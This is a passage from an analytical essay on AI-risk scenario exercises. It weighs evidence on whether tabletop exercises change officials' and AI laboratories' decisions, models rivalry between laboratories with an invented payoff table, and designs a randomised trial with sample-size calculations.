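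The finding that firmly held views change least is less certain, because the confidence scale may explain it, but it still seems a reasonable guess for AI. Many people who run AI companies have argued publicly for years about how dangerous the technology is, and an afternoon's exercise is unlikely to change their minds. An official who has never thought about the subject has fewer settled opinions, so an exercise may influence her more. It may also mislead her more, because she knows less to check it against.

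Healey and Hodgkinson found that scenarios helped least when players had done very well with their old strategy, which should worry anyone planning exercises for AI laboratories. The Government Office for Science notes that revenue at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing severalfold each year. Their managers have had excellent results from building more capable models quickly, much like the game's most successful players with their old strategy. However, the finding comes from one business simulation, and the laboratories' managers may worry about their product more than most successful managers do. The finding is also less relevant to governments, which have no comparable record of success with AI.

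The need for participants who have the authority to act applies most directly to AI exercises. At Alpha-a, the exercise stalled because the chief executive wanted to expand, and the British government didn't finish acting on many of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus. Officials who play the president in an exercise can't give the president's orders afterward. At an AI lab, a safety researcher may leave an exercise convinced that the company should delay a model, but only the chief executive can delay it. CISA's exercises avoided part of this problem because the agency could also write the playbook.

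### How does rivalry between laboratories matter?

In most of the earlier studies, managers could act on what they had learned without worrying much about competitors. But an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the delay may not prevent the danger.

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to launch a new model now or wait for better safeguards. Launching before the rival is worth 20, launching at the same time is worth 10, and launching second is worth nothing. Each early launch has a 6 percent chance of causing an accident in which both companies would lose 100. The numbers are invented. The table shows the first company's average payoff.

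| | Rival launches now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| First company launches now | −2 | 14 |
| First company waits | −6 | 10 |

If both launch now, for example, each gains 10 but expects to lose 6 from its own launch and 6 from its rival's, which leaves −2. Both would do better if they both waited, but whatever the rival does, the first company does better by launching.

If the chance of an accident is *r*, launching now beats waiting by 10 − 100*r*, whatever the rival does. The company will therefore launch whenever it thinks *r* is below 10 percent. An exercise that tripled its managers' estimate of *r*, from 2 to 6 percent, would look very successful on a questionnaire, but the company would still launch.

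Scenario work may therefore achieve more if it helps rivals reach an agreement that each can check. Anthropic similarly distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from industry-wide arrangements, which it says need coordination with government. Several laboratories and a regulator could use a joint exercise to look for such an arrangement, while an exercise inside a single company could at most prepare that company to take part in one.

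Crisis stories might also make people less willing to cooperate, by convincing them that conflict is coming. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test of this. About half of the 42 participants were asked to imagine being the American president just after a Chinese breakthrough in AI. All of them then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The post tentatively concludes that imagining the scenario may raise these estimates. With about 21 people in each group, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.86 standard deviations, so it provides little evidence about smaller effects. The participants were also readers of an internet forum, not people negotiating a treaty.

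### Are short horizons an advantage?

Scenario exercises about AI can be evaluated sooner than the ferry company's choice of ship, which takes fifteen years to judge. Readers can check much of *AI 2027* within three years, and the British scenarios end in 2030. Researchers can ask participants for probabilities of events in the next twelve months and score them soon afterwards. They can also check whether an agency has changed its plans while the people who attended the exercise still work there.

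But scenarios about AI go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. An organization that holds an exercise every four years, as the US Coast Guard does, would be working with outdated assumptions much of the time.

Fast change also makes simple before-and-after surveys less reliable. Someone who took part in an exercise in June 2026 and answered a follow-up survey in September would have read about the Hugging Face attack in between. She might have become more worried even without the exercise. Only a comparison group that saw the same news can show how much of the change came from the scenarios.

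### How much could these exercises help?

An optimist can reasonably argue that scenarios should help most with AI. Officials have no past emergency of this kind to learn from. They may have only days to respond, so they would benefit from knowing in advance whom to call and what powers they have. In the fishery experiment, scenarios led people to choose more robust policies. An exercise also costs little compared with a training run or a pandemic, and Britain's Coronavirus Act shows that work done after an exercise can become law when an emergency arrives. Anthropic found in July that its tests had relied largely on one layer of protection, which is the kind of weakness a tabletop exercise is well suited to look for.

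A sceptic can accept most of this and still doubt that scenarios will improve strategy. The people who write AI scenarios usually have strong opinions about AI, and those who attend often share them. All five Intelligence Rising games held at conferences, for example, were at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement already worry about AI. A vivid story can make them more certain without giving them new evidence. Officials who rehearse a rogue AI attack may prepare for that and neglect the accident that happens instead, much as Britain prepared for influenza before covid-19. When laboratories did slow down in 2026, they had facts about their own models from tests and incidents, which are harder to dismiss than a story.

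The optimists' argument is strongest for emergency procedures. An exercise can show that two agencies each expect the other to call the laboratory, which is a problem even if the invented crisis was unrealistic. The sceptics have the better argument about beliefs and long-term strategy, where nobody has yet shown that AI scenarios make people's beliefs more accurate or their decisions better. Scenarios may still help there if they give decision makers an option they had not considered, which seems to have mattered at the whisky bottler and in the game about changing strategy.

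### How to test an AI exercise

A trial could start from the result at the US Department of Transportation, where the share of choices that were least flexible fell from 65 to 50 percent. Researchers would randomly assign officials and laboratory staff to spend a day on either several contrasting AI scenarios or an ordinary strategy discussion. Both groups would get the same facts about AI and equally good facilitators.

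Both groups would then make 13 choices, each between a more flexible option and a less flexible one. One choice might be whether a benefits office should sign a ten-year contract for one company's AI system or a two-year contract that costs more but can be extended. For a laboratory, a choice might be whether to release a model to everyone at once or in stages.

If every choice were independent, the number needed in each group would be

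*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.65 − 0.50)²

= 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225 ≈ 166 choices.

The first bracket is the same as in the earlier calculation for firms. The second adds up how much yes-or-no choices vary in each group, and the last is the difference to detect.

But one person's choices resemble each other. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.3 (an assumption), the researchers need more choices by a factor of

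1 + (13 − 1) × 0.3 = 4.6.

That makes about 764 choices per group, or 59 people making 13 choices each. Treating the choices as independent would have made 13 people per group seem enough.

Each group needs more than 59 people if they discuss the scenarios together. If they meet in sessions of 12, and the average answers of two people in the same session have a correlation of 0.1 (also an assumption), the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, to about 124 people in each group, or 11 sessions. Shenk and colleagues' ten exercises, with 119 people, were nearly large enough to be one of this trial's two groups.

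The effect may well be smaller than 15 percentage points, because the transport workshop had no comparison group. If the true difference were 7.5 points, the trial would need about 233 people in each group before allowing for the sessions, roughly four times as many as for a 15-point difference.

A fall in inflexible choices isn't automatically good, so the researchers should decide in advance which choices justify paying for flexibility. They should also publish their full list of outcomes before the first session. The public registry entry for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a survey experiment from June 2026, shows what such a list can contain. Along with people's opinions, it includes something they do, signing up to learn new skills. For an exercise with officials and laboratories, the list could look like this:

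| Outcome | When to measure it | What would count as a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Inflexible choices among the 13 | Before, the same day and three months later | A larger fall than in the comparison group, mainly where flexibility is worth its price |
| Probabilities for 20 events in the coming year | Before and after, with scores a year later | More accurate probabilities |
| Probabilities that AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030 | Before and after | Totals that stay at 100 percent, with a new fact behind any large change |
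| Changes to written plans and budgets | Six and twelve months later | Specific changes that nobody had proposed beforehand |
| Response to a surprise drill | Six months later | Fewer missed steps and faster contact with the right people |

Independent judges who don't know which day each person attended should assess the plans and the drill. The evaluation could also record participants' opinions of the day, but only to explain the other results.

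The researchers would also want to check that their questionnaire can detect a change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to give an extra group articles about severe dangers from AI and see whether their answers change after a single reading session. If their answers stay the same, an insensitive questionnaire could explain a null result for the scenarios.

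A separate trial could test scenarios on people who only read them. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts, including a news article about AI that avoided existential risk and part of *Situational Awareness*, a vivid essay about the near future of AI. Researchers could use the same method to compare a set of contrasting scenarios, a plain summary of the evidence and *AI 2027*. Participants would read alone, so the analysis would not need to account for group sessions.

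The laboratories might refuse to have their managers randomly chosen to attend. Organizers could then offer the exercise to everyone, randomly assign half to attend in spring and the rest in autumn, and measure both groups in summer. Anyone already planning a series of ten sessions could do this at little extra cost.
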